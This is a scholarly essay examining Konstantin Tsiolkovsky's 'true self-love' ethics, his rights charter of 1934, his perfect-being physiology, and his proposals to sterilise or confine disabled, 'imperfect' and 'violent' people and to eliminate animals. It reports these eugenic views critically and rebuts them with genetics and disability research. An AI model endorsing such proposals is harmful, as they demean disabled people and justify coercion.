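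Tsiolkovsky's appeal to self-interest gives less support to a duty to end all suffering than he suggests. If a man has a toothache today, the pain belongs to the atoms now in his head, and my atom is not one of them. By the time my atom becomes part of someone else, his toothache will almost certainly be over. True self-love therefore gives me a reason to care which kinds of creatures will exist in the future, but hardly any reason to relieve this man's pain now.

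### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi made a related argument in papers of 1953 and 1955. He said that to compare two societies impartially, a person should imagine having to join one of them, with an equal chance of ending up in any member's position and having that member's tastes as well as income. If the members' lives are worth u₁, u₂, … uₙ, the expected value of joining is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n. A rational chooser would therefore prefer the society with the higher average.

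For Harsanyi the lottery is imaginary. People who already want to be impartial can use it to work out what impartiality requires, but an egoist can ignore it. Tsiolkovsky thinks the lottery is real and that everyone, including the egoist, is already in it. But Harsanyi's chooser does not know whose position he will have, so anyone's toothache today counts for him as much as one tomorrow. Tsiolkovsky's atom is already in a particular person's head, so self-interest gives it no such reason to care about the pain other people feel today.

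In the *Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky also uses the weight of living matter to estimate an atom's odds of entering a human or an animal. For each square kilometre of the Earth, he allows 0.2 tonnes of human beings, up to ten times as much livestock, and 20 million tonnes of air, water and soil in circulation. He calculates that an atom spends about two months in a human brain and then waits about a billion years to enter another. The wait is about 100 million years for domestic animals, and the same for wild vertebrates. If the Earth stayed as it was, an atom would therefore live about twenty animal lives for every human one. He thought the life of higher animals was burdensome and undesirable, so on these figures an egoist should worry much more about animals than about people.

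In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to Harsanyi that someone choosing the society he must live in permanently would look first at the worst position rather than gamble on average welfare. This objection has less force against Tsiolkovsky, because his atom lives infinitely many times rather than gambling once. In the long run it will get terrible and good lives in proportion to their frequency, so its welfare per life will equal the average.

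### Abolishing a life or improving it

Suppose there are ten lives of equal length and an atom is equally likely to enter any of them. Six are worth +10 to whoever lives them, three are worth +2, and one is so painful that it is worth −50.

| What changes | Lives available afterwards | Average per life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | six at +10, three at +2, one at −50 | 1.6 |
| Someone abolishes the worst life | six at +10, three at +2 | 7.3 |
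| Someone improves the worst life to +2 | six at +10, four at +2 | 6.8 |
| Someone improves the worst life to +10 | seven at +10, three at +2 | 7.6 |
| Someone abolishes the worst life and the three at +2 | six at +10 | 10 |

Abolishing the worst life greatly raises the atom's prospects, as Tsiolkovsky says. But improving it does too, and is the better option whenever the improved life is above the average of the others (here 7.3). To argue from self-interest to elimination, he needs the further premise that bad lives cannot become good enough, or cannot do so soon enough.

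He does have such a premise. He grants in the *Ethics* that animals might evolve into higher rational beings, as the ancestors of humans did, but objects that this would take millions of years and their atoms would suffer all the while. He thinks it "infinitely more reasonable" to let the best human beings multiply instead. This may be right about mice, but it is plainly wrong about a person with a curable illness. The number of such people depends on medicine, which has advanced a great deal since 1903. The arithmetic also doesn't favour replacing a miserable person over curing him, since the average is again 7.6 if someone with a life at +10 takes his place.

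The last row of the table is more awkward because the atom does better if the three lives at +2 disappear, even though they are worth living and, in this example, need not involve any suffering. Having fewer places to live only makes the atom wait longer between lives, and Tsiolkovsky insists that it does not notice waiting. Followed consistently, self-interest would favor a universe that contains one supremely happy being, with all other matter asleep until its turn.

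In *Love for Oneself*, Tsiolkovsky calls for the Earth's population to grow 500- to 1,000-fold because, he says, only then will humanity be strong enough to stop imperfect people and animals from multiplying. He treats population growth here as a means to that end, so the passage does not show whether he valued happy beings for their own sake.

### What he wanted to maximise

Classical utilitarians hold that we should produce the greatest possible sum of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering is the only moral aim, or that it outweighs all others. Both would welcome a universe full of beings who are always happy. They disagree about an empty universe, which contains neither suffering nor happiness, so critics say that negative utilitarianism would support destroying the world.

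Tsiolkovsky often seems to define the good negatively, as the absence of suffering. In *Love for Oneself*, he says that organisms are happy if they "do not experience any suffering", and he describes the perfection of the universe in the same terms. According to *Scientific Ethics*, the morality of the cosmos requires that there be no suffering anywhere, and the mature beings leave an atom only two possibilities, the peace of nonexistence or a great and beautiful life. He calls that peace "nirvana" and does not object to it. In the *Ethics*, he says that life would be worth living even if bliss were only the absence of severe pain.

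His discussion of extinction in the *Ethics* supports the same reading. The German pessimists Schopenhauer and Hartmann had thought that existence was on balance an evil, and Tsiolkovsky took them to want a skilful end to all life. He replies that his own goal is the opposite, the eternal continuation of life for the sake of knowledge and mastery of the world. But his main argument against extinction is that it would not work, rather than that it would destroy a great deal of happiness. If humanity killed itself, its atoms would live in animals. If it first killed every plant and animal, life would start again after a million or a decillion years, lambs would again groan in the teeth of tigers, and to the atoms it would seem that no time had passed. He says that the gain from this second plan "would not be great", which is a strange description of a plan that kills everyone. He concludes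 that since we cannot extinguish life for good, we had better perfect it, or at least make it bearable. If he thought that happy life was good in itself, he would not need to base the case for perfecting life on the impossibility of ending it.

His one other argument against extinction does not depend on life returning. We do not know whether life is worth living, and it would be rash to act on the pessimists' answer now, because rational beings may find out if they survive, whereas animals and plants never will. This is a good argument, and a negative utilitarian could accept it too.

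The evidence for a classical reading is strongest in the last essay, from 1935. Tsiolkovsky asks there what meaning the universe would have if intelligent, feeling life did not fill it, and why the suns should waste their energy. He also says that when a mature civilisation replaces primitive animals with its own kind, the result is "millions of times better". A strict negative utilitarian would be satisfied once the animals were gone and would not count the settlers' arrival as a further improvement.

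The *Ethics* also contains a small calculus of happiness. He treats every sensation as a positive or negative number and draws a life as a curve, with time along the horizontal axis and the intensity of pleasure or pain on the vertical. The value of the life is the area under the curve, where areas below the axis count as negative. If *y* is the intensity at time *x* and the life ends at *x*₃, his hypothesis about mortal creatures is

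∫ *y* d*x* = 0, taken from 0 to *x*₃.

He supposed that pleasure is a speeding-up of vibrations in the brain and pain a slowing-down. Since a body ends at the rate at which it began, like a pendulum returning to its starting point, the joys and sorrows of a life must cancel out. It follows, he says, that the pleasures of tea, coffee and loud music are offset by gloom. Only immortals can have a lasting surplus of pleasure. He doubted the hypothesis "very strongly", but he still asked whether it is worth living in order to receive nothing, and answered that we live for the sake of a future life that is immortal and blissful. A classical utilitarian would agree that a life in which the pleasures exactly balance the pains is worth nothing, while a negative utilitarian would call it worse than nothing, because no amount of pleasure can make up for the pain.

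Neither reading fits everything, and Tsiolkovsky may not have had a settled view, since he thought the future would bring both the end of suffering and an immense amount of happiness. The argument from self-love instead supports a concern for the average quality of life. An atom will live infinitely many times whatever happens, so it can only want better lives, not more of them. Nonexistence does not affect the average. This explains why he could treat nonexistence and a great life as equally acceptable for an atom, and why extinction did not strike him as a loss, but not why he wanted every sun to have inhabitants. That wish seems to come from his feeling that an empty universe would be pointless, which he never derived from self-love.

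### Why care about a life you will not remember?

The third premise is that I have reason to want my atom's later lives to go well. This isn't obvious, even if the atom is what feels. In the *Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky claims the Roman poet Lucretius as an ally who did not believe in death. But in the third book of *On the Nature of Things*, Lucretius argues that even if time gathered our matter together after death, arranged it as it is now and brought it back to life, this would not concern us, because the chain of our memory would have been broken. Lucretius allows the atoms to return to their old arrangement, which is far more than Tsiolkovsky offers.

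Williams's torture victim dreads pain that he will feel after losing his memories, but he keeps his body and brain. The next creature to contain my atom will share nothing with me except that atom, which I have never noticed. If that creature's suffering matters to me, the natural explanation is that suffering matters whoever has it.

The Buddhist monk Śāntideva drew this conclusion in the eighth century. He was answering people who say they need not relieve the pain of others because it does not hurt them. He replies that the pain of their next life does not hurt them now either, and that they are wrong to think "that will be me", since one person dies and another is born. If they still try to prevent pain in their next life, they should do the same for other people. Pain has no owner, he says, and we should prevent it simply because it is pain. Śāntideva and Tsiolkovsky both start from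 rebirth and end with a duty to remove all suffering, but Śāntideva's argument does not depend on an immortal particle, and its conclusion covers the man with toothache today.

If Tsiolkovsky had argued in this way, he would have lost his egoistic argument but kept his aim. He might also have had to examine his methods more closely, because someone who cares about creatures for their own sake may well mind if they disappear, even if happier ones replace them. True self-love gives no reason to mind in that case, since an atom has no stake in a creature it has left.

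### If the future is blissful anyway

The better the universe already is, the less reason an egoist has to improve it. In *Love for Oneself*, Tsiolkovsky counts at least a million billion solar systems and supposes that perhaps one planet in a billion is still, like the Earth, in a state of painful development. That makes about a million such planets. If an egoist's next life were equally likely to be on any planet, the chance of its being on one of these would be one in a billion. Perfecting the whole Earth would reduce that chance by only one in a million billion, which is too little to motivate an egoist.

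Tsiolkovsky saw the difficulty, and in the *Ethics* he even allows that death on Earth might seem to lead straight to bliss in the heavens. He answers, and repeats in *Scientific Ethics*, that gravity ties our atoms to the Earth for millions or billions of years, so our next lives will most probably be here. Even an atom that escapes may come back. This restores a selfish reason to care about the Earth in particular, and it is a sensible answer if one accepts the rest of his view.

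This appeal to self-interest conflicts with Tsiolkovsky's own timetable. He estimates that an atom leaving a human brain will take about 100 million years to enter a domestic animal, and he expects animals to have vanished from the Earth in a thousandth of that time. He therefore concludes that we pass from death directly to an "angelic" existence. That would remove the fear his argument relies on, yet he writes that a "small fear" of living as an animal remains, and he hopes it will push people to end the suffering of everything alive.

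Tsiolkovsky could reply that the animals will vanish only if people work for it. In *New Ethics*, he argues that if rational beings stopped trying, the share of imperfect life would grow and atoms would suffer more. This shows that somebody must make the effort for the atoms' sake, but not that any particular person must, and someone who cares only about his own prospects will prefer to leave the work to others.

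Tsiolkovsky raises the objection himself in the *Ethics*. If I alone do evil while everybody else does good, the harm that comes back to me is tiny compared with the good others do for me, so perhaps I need not watch myself too closely. He answers that a bad example multiplies like a harmful bacterium, and that nobody can predict how far it will spread. He adds that wrongdoers suffer from their conscience, frighten their neighbours and risk losing their freedom. These points are reasonable, but most are ordinary reasons for behaving well that apply whether or not atoms are immortal.

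They also fail in the case of a secret wrong, as he admits. He imagines securing his own happiness by a slightly dirty act that no one will ever discover. The act would make his infinite future worse, but by so little that he could ignore it. Yet he says a person with a pure soul would not do it. He concludes that we cannot rely too much on reason alone and must keep the ideals we have inherited. He therefore has "two faiths", one in the conclusions of science and the other in the "Galilean teacher", Jesus, and says the second is his main guide in life.

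This is a large concession, because he had set out to give a morality to people who were not born like Socrates, and he now admits that in a hard case they need to be a bit like him. He may have become more confident in the argument later, since he does not repeat the admission in the booklets of 1928 and 1930, though he does not answer the objection there either.

### The same reward for Galileo and the warmongers

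Tsiolkovsky returned to the problem in the essay he dated 8 May 1935, in a section headed "Fluctuations, doubts, questions". In his theory, everyone goes on to one happy and perfect life after death, executioners and their victims alike, whether or not they deserve it. He finds this "unpleasant" and asks how those who start imperialist wars can receive the same reward as Galileo, Copernicus, Giordano Bruno and Gauss.

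Tsiolkovsky could not easily have avoided equal reward. Believers in karma can say that a murderer's next life will be worse than his victim's, because something of the murderer continues into it. Tsiolkovsky's atom carries neither guilt nor merit into its next life. Humanity as a whole may suffer for its cruelty by being reborn into a cruel world, but the kind and the cruel will have the same chances there. Equal reward is therefore unfair, and it also removes part of the motive that true self-love was meant to supply.

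He wavers on retribution after death. Scientifically, he says, it seems impossible, but many crimes go unpunished in this life, and it would be useful if people were certain of punishment later. Because he believed the universe was purposeful, he asks why something so useful should not exist. This is wishful thinking, and he partly recognizes it, since he soon repeats that science cannot confirm such rewards and punishments. He then suggests that belief in them may have served its purpose and that knowledge will eventually dispel it. Gratitude to nature and delight at the life to come might then restrain people as effectively as fear does.

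Perhaps they would, but people who behave well out of gratitude are not doing it for what they will get, since on his theory they will get it anyway. He had appealed to the same motive in the *Ethics*, writing that gratitude to the "First Cause" of the universe is enough to make us good, apart from the "scientific-egoistic" conclusions.

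## Which beings count as imperfect and how they are to disappear

In his rules of 1928, Tsiolkovsky wanted imperfect people and animals to leave no descendants. He explained this most fully in a short essay of March 1934, "The Rights of Matter and Lower Beings and the Duties of the Higher". The essay begins with the rational beings who run the universe, whose atoms will later pass through stones, plants and animals. In his view, stones are powerless, and plants and lower animals cannot reason, so none of them can have duties. But they have rights, which rational beings must put into effect for them.

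### The rights of 1934

He gives separate rights to four classes of things:

| Class | Rights while it exists | What its matter may become |
|---|---|---|
| Inorganic matter | None listed | Plants and the lowest animals, or higher, happy beings |
| Plants and the lowest animals | None listed | Inorganic matter, plants and similar organisms, or higher beings |
| Animals | Freedom from torment and violent death | Inorganic matter, almost plant-like beings, or perfect beings |
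| Imperfect people | Food, life and a natural death, with help from the strong and as happy a life as possible | Inorganic matter, lower organic matter, or a perfect human being |

The rights in the last column belong to atoms. A dog can't benefit from the right to become a perfect being, because it will die before its atoms become part of one. Tsiolkovsky adds that no other births should take place, so matter may only lie dormant, live as something like a plant, or live as something perfect. It follows, strangely for a charter of animal rights, that the atoms in a stone have a right never to become part of a dog, and that rational beings have a duty to ensure there are no dogs.

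Tsiolkovsky believed that dead matter takes many millions of years to come to life by itself, but that reproduction turns it into living bodies quickly. Whoever controls reproduction therefore decides what kinds of beings it becomes. He thought people need to look after plants only for human benefit, because plants produce only plants. In his view, people may kill and eat the lowest animals, because the animals' matter then passes through a higher organism. He considered the existence of animals that can feel torment undesirable, because they lack reason and torment one another even when people leave them alone. He held that people should not hurt these animals but should prevent them from breeding until none are left.

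Predators, poisonous animals and pests were a harder case for Tsiolkovsky. He admits that people of his day lacked the strength and means to destroy them painlessly, and that mammals and some other vertebrates would certainly suffer. He says killing them this way violates no right, because the dead animal's matter passes into nonexistence, a lower life or a higher one. But he has just given animals a right to be free from torment and violent death. If the later fate of an animal's matter could cancel that right, no killing would violate anyone's rights, since all matter moves on in the same way. He would have been more consistent if he had said that people could not yet respect the right, or that killing wolves was the lesser evil.

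### Whom he counted as imperfect people

Tsiolkovsky's examples of imperfect people in the essay are "cripples, idiots, the weak, the violent" and others he does not name. "Idiot" was then a medical term for someone with a severe intellectual disability, as well as an insult. The word for a violent person, *nasil'nik*, now usually means a rapist, but Tsiolkovsky used it for anyone who coerces others. He later describes the non-violent people in the group as harmless "freaks" and unfortunates.

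His other lists differ. In *Love for Oneself*, Tsiolkovsky includes the sick and the feeble-minded. In "Earthly Ethics", dated 5 February 1934, Tsiolkovsky refers simply to "unsuccessful people". *New Ethics* (1926) has the longest reach. There Tsiolkovsky calls promiscuity, polygamy, celibacy and "unnatural" sexual behaviour very great crimes, because he thought they spread disease and infertility, and he would isolate people inclined to them as imperfect. (He excuses celibacy if it comes naturally.)

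Even the term "violent" could apply broadly. In *Nauchnaya etika* (2019), the online Russian text of *Scientific Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky calls capital, especially inherited capital, a *nasil'nik* (a violent person), and two sentences later he wants to restrict the freedom and reproduction of the violent. He may have included this to please the authorities, but read literally it covers a factory owner's heir who has never physically hurt anyone.

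Tsiolkovsky also discusses race, though not in the 1934 essay. In *Zhivaya vselennaya* (2021), the Russian text of *The Living Universe*, he remarks that apes and "lower races" might eventually have produced rational beings, but that higher races are displacing both. He approves of this displacement because evolution would take too long.

No sharp line separates these people from everyone else. In *Love for Oneself*, Tsiolkovsky says that even the best human beings are irrational, short-lived, sickly and prone to suffering. If that is right, all of humanity is imperfect, and some people are allowed to have children only because others are worse. He leaves the decision about who may have children to the most perfect people available.

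### Preventing births

In *Citizens of the Universe* (1933), Tsiolkovsky writes that everything that is bad, causes suffering or spreads insanity must disappear, but without cruelty. He thinks this is very easy because stopping the imperfect from reproducing is enough. In "Earthly Ethics", he bases this gentleness on true self-love and adds that we must help the weak in every way to reduce their torments.

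The practical details come from "Non-Resistance" (1920), whose title recalls Leo Tolstoy's teaching that one should not resist evil by force. Tsiolkovsky objects that without resistance, predators and bacteria would wipe out humanity, and even gentle farm animals would multiply until they had eaten all its food. So people have to fight, but they can do it by preventing births. Killing adults is in any case inefficient when they breed so fast. He compares it to pulling up weeds in the heat when you could have baked the soil and destroyed the seeds. He proposes dividing the land into isolated plots and treating each kind of creature differently:

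- People should destroy bacteria, harmful plants and insects outright, together with their seeds and eggs.
- They should castrate larger animals that have brains, or keep the sexes apart.
- Criminals and malicious people should live apart from the other sex or in childless marriages.
- People with physical, mental or moral imperfections may choose between celibacy and a childless marriage, which requires a "light operation" on the husband or the wife.

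The 1934 essay keeps the last of these arrangements. Imperfect people may marry if they can find someone willing. The violent also lose as much freedom as needed to make them harmless, but they should be as happy as their confinement permits. Tsiolkovsky accepts that their work will not always cover the cost of keeping them.

In *The Living Universe*, Tsiolkovsky imagined a rather pleasant life for the last land animals, in large scientific institutions where every day is like Shrovetide, the Russian pancake festival. Nobody kills or torments them, and their keepers stop them from tormenting each other. Sea animals were harder to eliminate because he could not divide the sea into plots. In 1920 he suggested cutting off the sunlight, and in *The Living Universe* the marine animals disappear after the light stops reaching the water and the oceans dry up. Unlike birth control, this would kill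 living animals, because the algae would die without light and the animals that depend on them would starve. He does not mention that these would include whales and seals, which are mammals and so can feel torment by his own account.

### Is "liquidation" a fair word?

Hagemeister writes that Tsiolkovsky wanted "the liquidation of all inferior beings", including physically and morally defective humans. Most readers will take this to mean that Tsiolkovsky wanted to kill them.

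In *The Living Universe*, written in 1918 or 1923, Tsiolkovsky describes future humans who "liquidate" unsuccessful life on other planets, as they had earlier put a merciful end to the torments of animals and imperfect people on Earth. But he soon explains that the creatures die painlessly and naturally, without offspring. The word "liquidate" did not yet have its later associations. In 1919 the Soviet government issued a decree on the liquidation of illiteracy, and Stalin announced the liquidation of the kulaks, the better-off peasants, as a class only at the end of 1929.

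The two 1928 booklets that Hagemeister cites do not support the charge that Tsiolkovsky proposed killing people either. In the cited pages of *Love for Oneself*, Tsiolkovsky asks for exceptional care for the imperfect, who will have no offspring and will fade away "in possible happiness". This is consistent with his granting them the right to a natural death six years later. *The Will of the Universe* describes the painless removal of rudimentary life from other planets and contains no proposal about disabled people on Earth.

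*New Ethics*, which Hagemeister does not cite here, is the clearest evidence. Tsiolkovsky forbids killing under any conditions, including war or a fight, and expressly protects cripples, the imperfect, murderers and thieves. If someone kills a robber who attacks him, society should excuse it as an accident but not approve of it. He would abolish the death penalty because courts have executed many innocent and great people, and because everyone would be happier without the fear of a violent death.

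"Non-Resistance" is less clear. It ends with four historical stages, from the destruction of everything harmful "by all means" to childless marriage. Tsiolkovsky does not exempt people from the first stage. However, he writes "as now" beside the second, in which isolation prevents offspring, so the first probably describes how people used to deal with wolves and criminals. Killing is not among the methods he lists for human beings in the same essay.

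"Liquidation" is misleading when applied to humans unless the writer explains it. From 1926 at the latest, Tsiolkovsky wanted every imperfect person to live out his life. But Hagemeister is right that Tsiolkovsky wanted whole categories of people to cease to exist. The means were compulsory sterilisation and, for some, confinement. "Liquidation" fits harmful animals better, since Tsiolkovsky accepted that people would have to kill many of them, painfully if necessary.

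### Whether a ban on children causes suffering

In the 1934 essay, Tsiolkovsky asks whether depriving imperfect people of children torments them and therefore violates their rights. "Not in the least!" he answers. He says they can marry and satisfy their parental instinct by helping to raise other people's children.

In this reply Tsiolkovsky already admits that they have a parental instinct to satisfy. He had been franker in 1920, when he conceded "one small dissatisfaction", having no descendants and no children of one's own to love. He thought it a great consolation that such people would never see an imperfect child suffer, or lose one. In 1926 he went further and called the loss of offspring more of a relief than a punishment, because the mother is spared pain and the husband is glad of it too.

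Tsiolkovsky may have been generalising from his own family when he described parenthood as a source of grief. In his autobiography of January 1935, he recalls that his mother had about thirteen children, suffered badly in childbirth and died at 38, he suspected from a failed abortion. His son Ignaty also died by suicide. His view is understandable given these losses, but many people want children anyway.

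His account of perfect beings also counts against him. In *Scientific Ethics*, he says that they leave any defective individual without offspring, and that this causes no suffering at all because they have no parental instincts or passions. Human beings do have them, so by the same reasoning the ban should hurt. And in "Evaluation of people", a short ranking of human worth from 1934, he repeatedly mentions that great men leave no offspring, alongside their poverty, imprisonment and torture. He seems to regard it as part of their bad luck, or at least humanity's. (Several of his examples are wrong, since Galileo, Kepler, Lamarck and Mendeleev all had children.)

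Many people are happy without children, but most of them were not forced into it. *The Cloak of Competence* (1967), by the anthropologist Robert Edgerton, describes the lives of former patients of a Californian institution for people with intellectual disabilities, which had sterilised most of them. Many resented the operation, partly because they saw it as permanent proof that others considered them defective. Teaching other people's children would not undo that harm.

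Sterilisation was not always a minor operation. In January 1934, two months before Tsiolkovsky's essay, a German law came into force that allowed courts to order the sterilisation of people with hereditary deafness, blindness, intellectual disability and other conditions. Doctors sterilised about 400,000 people, and historians estimate that about 5,000 died as a result, most of them women. Nothing in the essay suggests that Tsiolkovsky had this law in mind. In *New Ethics*, the wives of harmful men have the operation, so a woman could undergo surgery because of something her husband did.

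Tsiolkovsky could have argued more persuasively that the ban causes some suffering, but less than a child would endure in a miserable life. This was more or less his position in 1920. It has force for some severe inherited diseases, although it supports advising people against having children more readily than operating on them against their will. He could not easily use this argument in 1934, because he had summed up everyone's rights as the right not to experience any torment. The argument also conflicts with a law in *New Ethics* that nobody may force a person to do what he does not want unless that person has used violence. That law would protect a harmless disabled woman who wants a child.

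### How much imperfection is inherited

In "Non-Resistance", Tsiolkovsky dismisses the serious objection that bad qualities come from circumstances and not from heredity. He writes that it makes no difference, because we have to protect ourselves from them either way. This is a fair argument for locking up a violent man, but not for sterilising him, which does nothing for the next generation unless he would have passed his violence on.

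Tsiolkovsky was confident that a species would die out within a century if people kept its males and females apart. That works because only members of a species give birth to new members. It would not eliminate the people he considered imperfect, because they are often born to parents he would have considered sound, and accidents, infections and wars disable more people in every generation.

Even with inherited conditions, progress can be extremely slow. Many occur only in people who receive the same gene variant from both parents. If the variant makes up a fraction *q* of the copies of that gene in the population, and people mate at random, about *q*² of them will have the condition. Suppose none of these people ever has children. After *n* generations the fraction falls from *q*₀ to *q*ₙ, where

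*n* = 1/*q*ₙ − 1/*q*₀.

Reducing a condition from one person in 100 (*q*₀ = 0.1) to one in 10,000 (*q*ₙ = 0.01) would therefore take 100 − 10 = 90 generations, or over two thousand years. It would take this long because most copies of a rare variant are in healthy carriers, whom the ban does not cover. When one person in 10,000 is affected, there are about 200 carriers for each affected person. The British geneticist R. C. Punnett had published calculations of this kind in 1917, before Tsiolkovsky wrote in 1934 that imperfect people would "soon" die out.

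*New Ethics* extends the ban to some people who have done nothing wrong. Any children a murderer already has may live freely and marry but not reproduce, and neither may his grandchildren or great-grandchildren. If there were a gene for murder, this rule would cover some carriers but miss any among the murderer's siblings and cousins. It also punishes people for their ancestry, and Tsiolkovsky admits only that it is "strict".

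By 1935 Tsiolkovsky had come to doubt how much heredity mattered. In his autobiography he observes that Faraday, Newton, Edison and many others had no talented ancestors, and concludes that circumstances create a genius more than parents do. He does not deny heredity altogether, but he says that nobody can predict what a child will become. This is a problem for his programme, which requires someone to decide who should not have children.

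### When the criteria conflict

Tsiolkovsky judges beings by whether they can suffer, can reason, do harm and are useful. He never ranks these criteria, but they often lead to the same judgment. A wolf, for example, can suffer, cannot reason, kills sheep and is no use to a shepherd.

A healthy dog with a kind owner is a harder case. It harms nobody and suffers little, so the objection must be that it can't reason. *New Ethics* supports this reading. Tsiolkovsky warns there that unless we get rid of animals, we risk living an animal life, "that is, unconscious". But plants are even less able to reason than dogs, and he lets them stay if they are useful, keeping crops and destroying weeds without hesitation. He can allow this because he believes that a plant feels hardly anything, and compares its condition to healthy sleep.

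Perhaps Tsiolkovsky cares chiefly about the risk of suffering, and values reason because rational beings can protect themselves. On this reading, a plant is safe because it barely feels and a perfect being is safe because it is powerful, but a dog can suffer and depends on others to prevent it. This is the most coherent version of his view, but it does not require the dog to disappear. A civilisation that could empty the oceans could presumably look after its dogs, as the keepers in *The Living Universe* do. To exclude a happy dog, he has to argue that its matter would be better off in a perfect being, which does not depend on whether the dog suffers.

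A disabled person who is content with life is a harder case for Tsiolkovsky. A man might be unable to walk but enjoy his days, work as a bookkeeper and never have hurt anyone. He meets the tests of reason, harmlessness and usefulness, and suffers no more than his neighbours, yet he belongs to the first group on the 1934 list. Tsiolkovsky seems to assume that such a life must be a bad one. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, in "The Disability Paradox" (1999), found that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Some disabled people do suffer greatly, but Tsiolkovsky would have to ask them to find out, and his category includes them whatever they answer.

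Tsiolkovsky himself counted as imperfect. In his autobiography, he calls his life after scarlet fever the biography of a *kaleka* (cripple), a word he had also used in his essay of the previous year. He describes deafness as a terrible misfortune that he would wish on no one, but he also believed that it had driven him to work, and that his siblings had achieved less because they were "normal and happy". He had children, although his own rule, strictly applied, would have forbidden it. Applying the rule to him would not have prevented any deafness, because his came from an infection and could not be inherited.

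In 1920 Tsiolkovsky said that there may be useful people and even geniuses among the imperfect and the criminal, and that their line should continue and improve through suitable marriages. This exception might have saved him, but such people are hard to identify in time. When he married in 1880, 23 years before his rocket paper, an official judging his case would have seen a nearly deaf young schoolteacher with little formal education.

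The exception also shows how usefulness can conflict with preventing suffering. Suppose a brilliant chemist is in constant pain from a disease she may pass on. She should have no children if the aim is to protect atoms from painful lives, but she should have them if the aim is to multiply talent. In 1920 Tsiolkovsky would apparently have let her, and in *New Ethics* he even relaxes the ban for murderers with special gifts, so a talented murderer could become a father while the harmless bookkeeper could not. Self-love might justify such exceptions if one genius saves many others from pain, but the atoms in the chemist's children would still have painful lives. The essay of March 1934 contains no such exception, so under its rules the chemist may marry and teach other people's children but may not have her own.

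## Perfect beings and the selection of the best

Tsiolkovsky wanted to prevent imperfect births to make room for better beings. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he wants higher beings to put all their strength into multiplying perfect beings, so that the perfect fill the world as quickly as possible. Across his writings, perfect beings have healthy bodies, great knowledge, very long lives and enough power over nature to protect themselves. They are happy, do not suffer, and lack sexual passion and parental instinct.

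According to Hagemeister, Tsiolkovsky called sexual reproduction "humiliating" and thought the passions behind it led only to decay. The lack of parental instinct would also make a ban on children painless.

But he wanted the people who would lead the way to perfection to keep these instincts. In "The Ideal Order of Life" (1917), Tsiolkovsky says that communities should elect people who love their children and combine fertility with chastity. He never explains how their descendants would lose these instincts. As long as people choose whether to become parents, those who want children will tend to have more, so the instincts should persist. They could fade only if society completely controlled reproduction.

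### Larger brains and better lungs

The most detailed physiology is in "The Animal of Space" (1929), where Tsiolkovsky complains that human beings do not have a single decent organ. We breathe in and out through the same opening, which he compares to simple animals expelling waste through the mouth. He would prefer air to flow through the lungs in one direction, and suspects that birds might breathe this way. Physiologists later confirmed that air does flow one way through much of a bird's lung.

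Tsiolkovsky thought the human brain could grow to two or three times its size on Earth. He said the result would be ugly, but that people can get used to anything. A larger head would make birth more difficult, so he proposed delivering the embryo early and letting it develop in an artificial medium. He also expected the first stage of brain growth to make people religious and self-denying, so that they would leave no children, and the second to make them pessimists who would fall ill and die young. Only in the third stage would greater knowledge restore a balance between concern for others and concern for oneself and one's offspring.

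On worlds with weaker gravity, brains could be larger still. If an animal keeps its shape but becomes *k* times taller, its weight grows as *k*³, while the strength of its bones grows only as *k*². On a planet with half the Earth's gravity, it could be twice as tall, with a brain eight times as massive. On the Moon, which has a sixth of our gravity, it could be six times as tall, with a brain 216 times as massive. (The online Russian text has sixteen times as tall, which must be a misprint.) The mechanics is right, but a bigger brain is not necessarily a better one. A sperm whale's brain weighs about six times as much as ours. Tsiolkovsky accepted that structure matters too, and he thought sea animals could not progress further because they cannot light fires or build industry under water.

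### An animal that lives on sunlight

Tsiolkovsky then asks whether an animal needs food or air. Some simple animals contain chlorophyll, the green pigment that lets plants use sunlight. He imagines a larger animal that contains chlorophyll and exchanges only energy with its surroundings. Its tissues produce carbon dioxide and other waste, which stay in its blood. Sunlight turns the waste back into oxygen, sugar and other nutrients, which the tissues use again.

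He compares the animal to a sealed glass sphere of soil, plants and animals, like the vessel in *Scientific Ethics*. In the 1929 essay, he describes the sphere as transparent and the animal's skin as "impermeable", although the skin would have to let light through. Popular descriptions often give the animal a transparent skin, a detail that comes from his science-fiction book *Dreams of Earth and Sky* (1895), where the inhabitants of airless space have glassy skin and green, wing-like flaps.

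Sunlight could supply enough energy for these animals, but they would need the flaps to catch it. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, and sunlight in space near the Earth supplies about 1,360 watts per square metre. In "The Ideal Order of Life", Tsiolkovsky cites the botanist Timiryazev's estimate that a field captures at most 2% of the energy in sunlight, and mentions experiments that reached 5%. At 5%, an animal that uses as much energy as a resting human would need 100 / (1,360 × 0.05), or about 1.5 square metres of surface facing the Sun. At 2%, it would need about 3.7 square metres. A person facing the Sun exposes well under one square metre.

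A sealed body of constant mass cannot grow or give birth, so Tsiolkovsky proposes a metamorphosis like a caterpillar's. The young animal hatches from an egg on a planet with air and water, grows, breathes and reproduces. It then loses its lungs, sweat glands and digestive organs, seals itself off, and moves into space.

This animal would fit his ethics well, since it never has to kill anything for food and can live wherever there is a star. However, he presents it as a possibility and does not say that all perfect beings are like this. He also does not explain how a being that cannot suffer would notice an injury.

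### Humanity as radiation

Many accounts of Tsiolkovsky go further and say that he expected humanity to give up bodies and turn into rays, "immortal in time and infinite in space". The quotation comes from Chizhevsky's report of his conversations with Tsiolkovsky. Hagemeister presents the idea in his main text as Tsiolkovsky's own view and identifies the source only in a footnote. He also recalls a 1992 conference in Kaluga where speakers passionately discussed what this "radiant" humanity would be like. The online edition of "The Animal of Space" carries the heading "Radiant Humanity Project", although the essay doesn't contain the idea.

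Chizhevsky was a close friend and could well have heard something like this. But he wrote his memoirs of Tsiolkovsky mostly late in life, more than twenty years after the conversations, and the published versions differ. He also studied the Sun's effects on living things, and Hagemeister counts him among the Russian scientists looking for a hidden, all-powerful radiation. He could easily have made his friend's speculations sound more like his own.

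Tsiolkovsky's late writings give limited support to the report that he expected humanity to end as light. In his essay of May 1935, he suggests that energy is a very simple kind of matter and that "spirits" made of finer matter might one day arise from ours. But he also expects denser matter to arise, and in 1929 he had compared the history of the universe to a wavy road that slopes downwards overall, towards ever denser and more complex matter. If humanity became light, it would be going against that overall trend. He may have talked about radiant beings as one possibility, but the report is too weak to show that he believed they were humanity's final state. His ethics does not need them, because an embodied being that never suffers would already satisfy it.

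### Finding the best people

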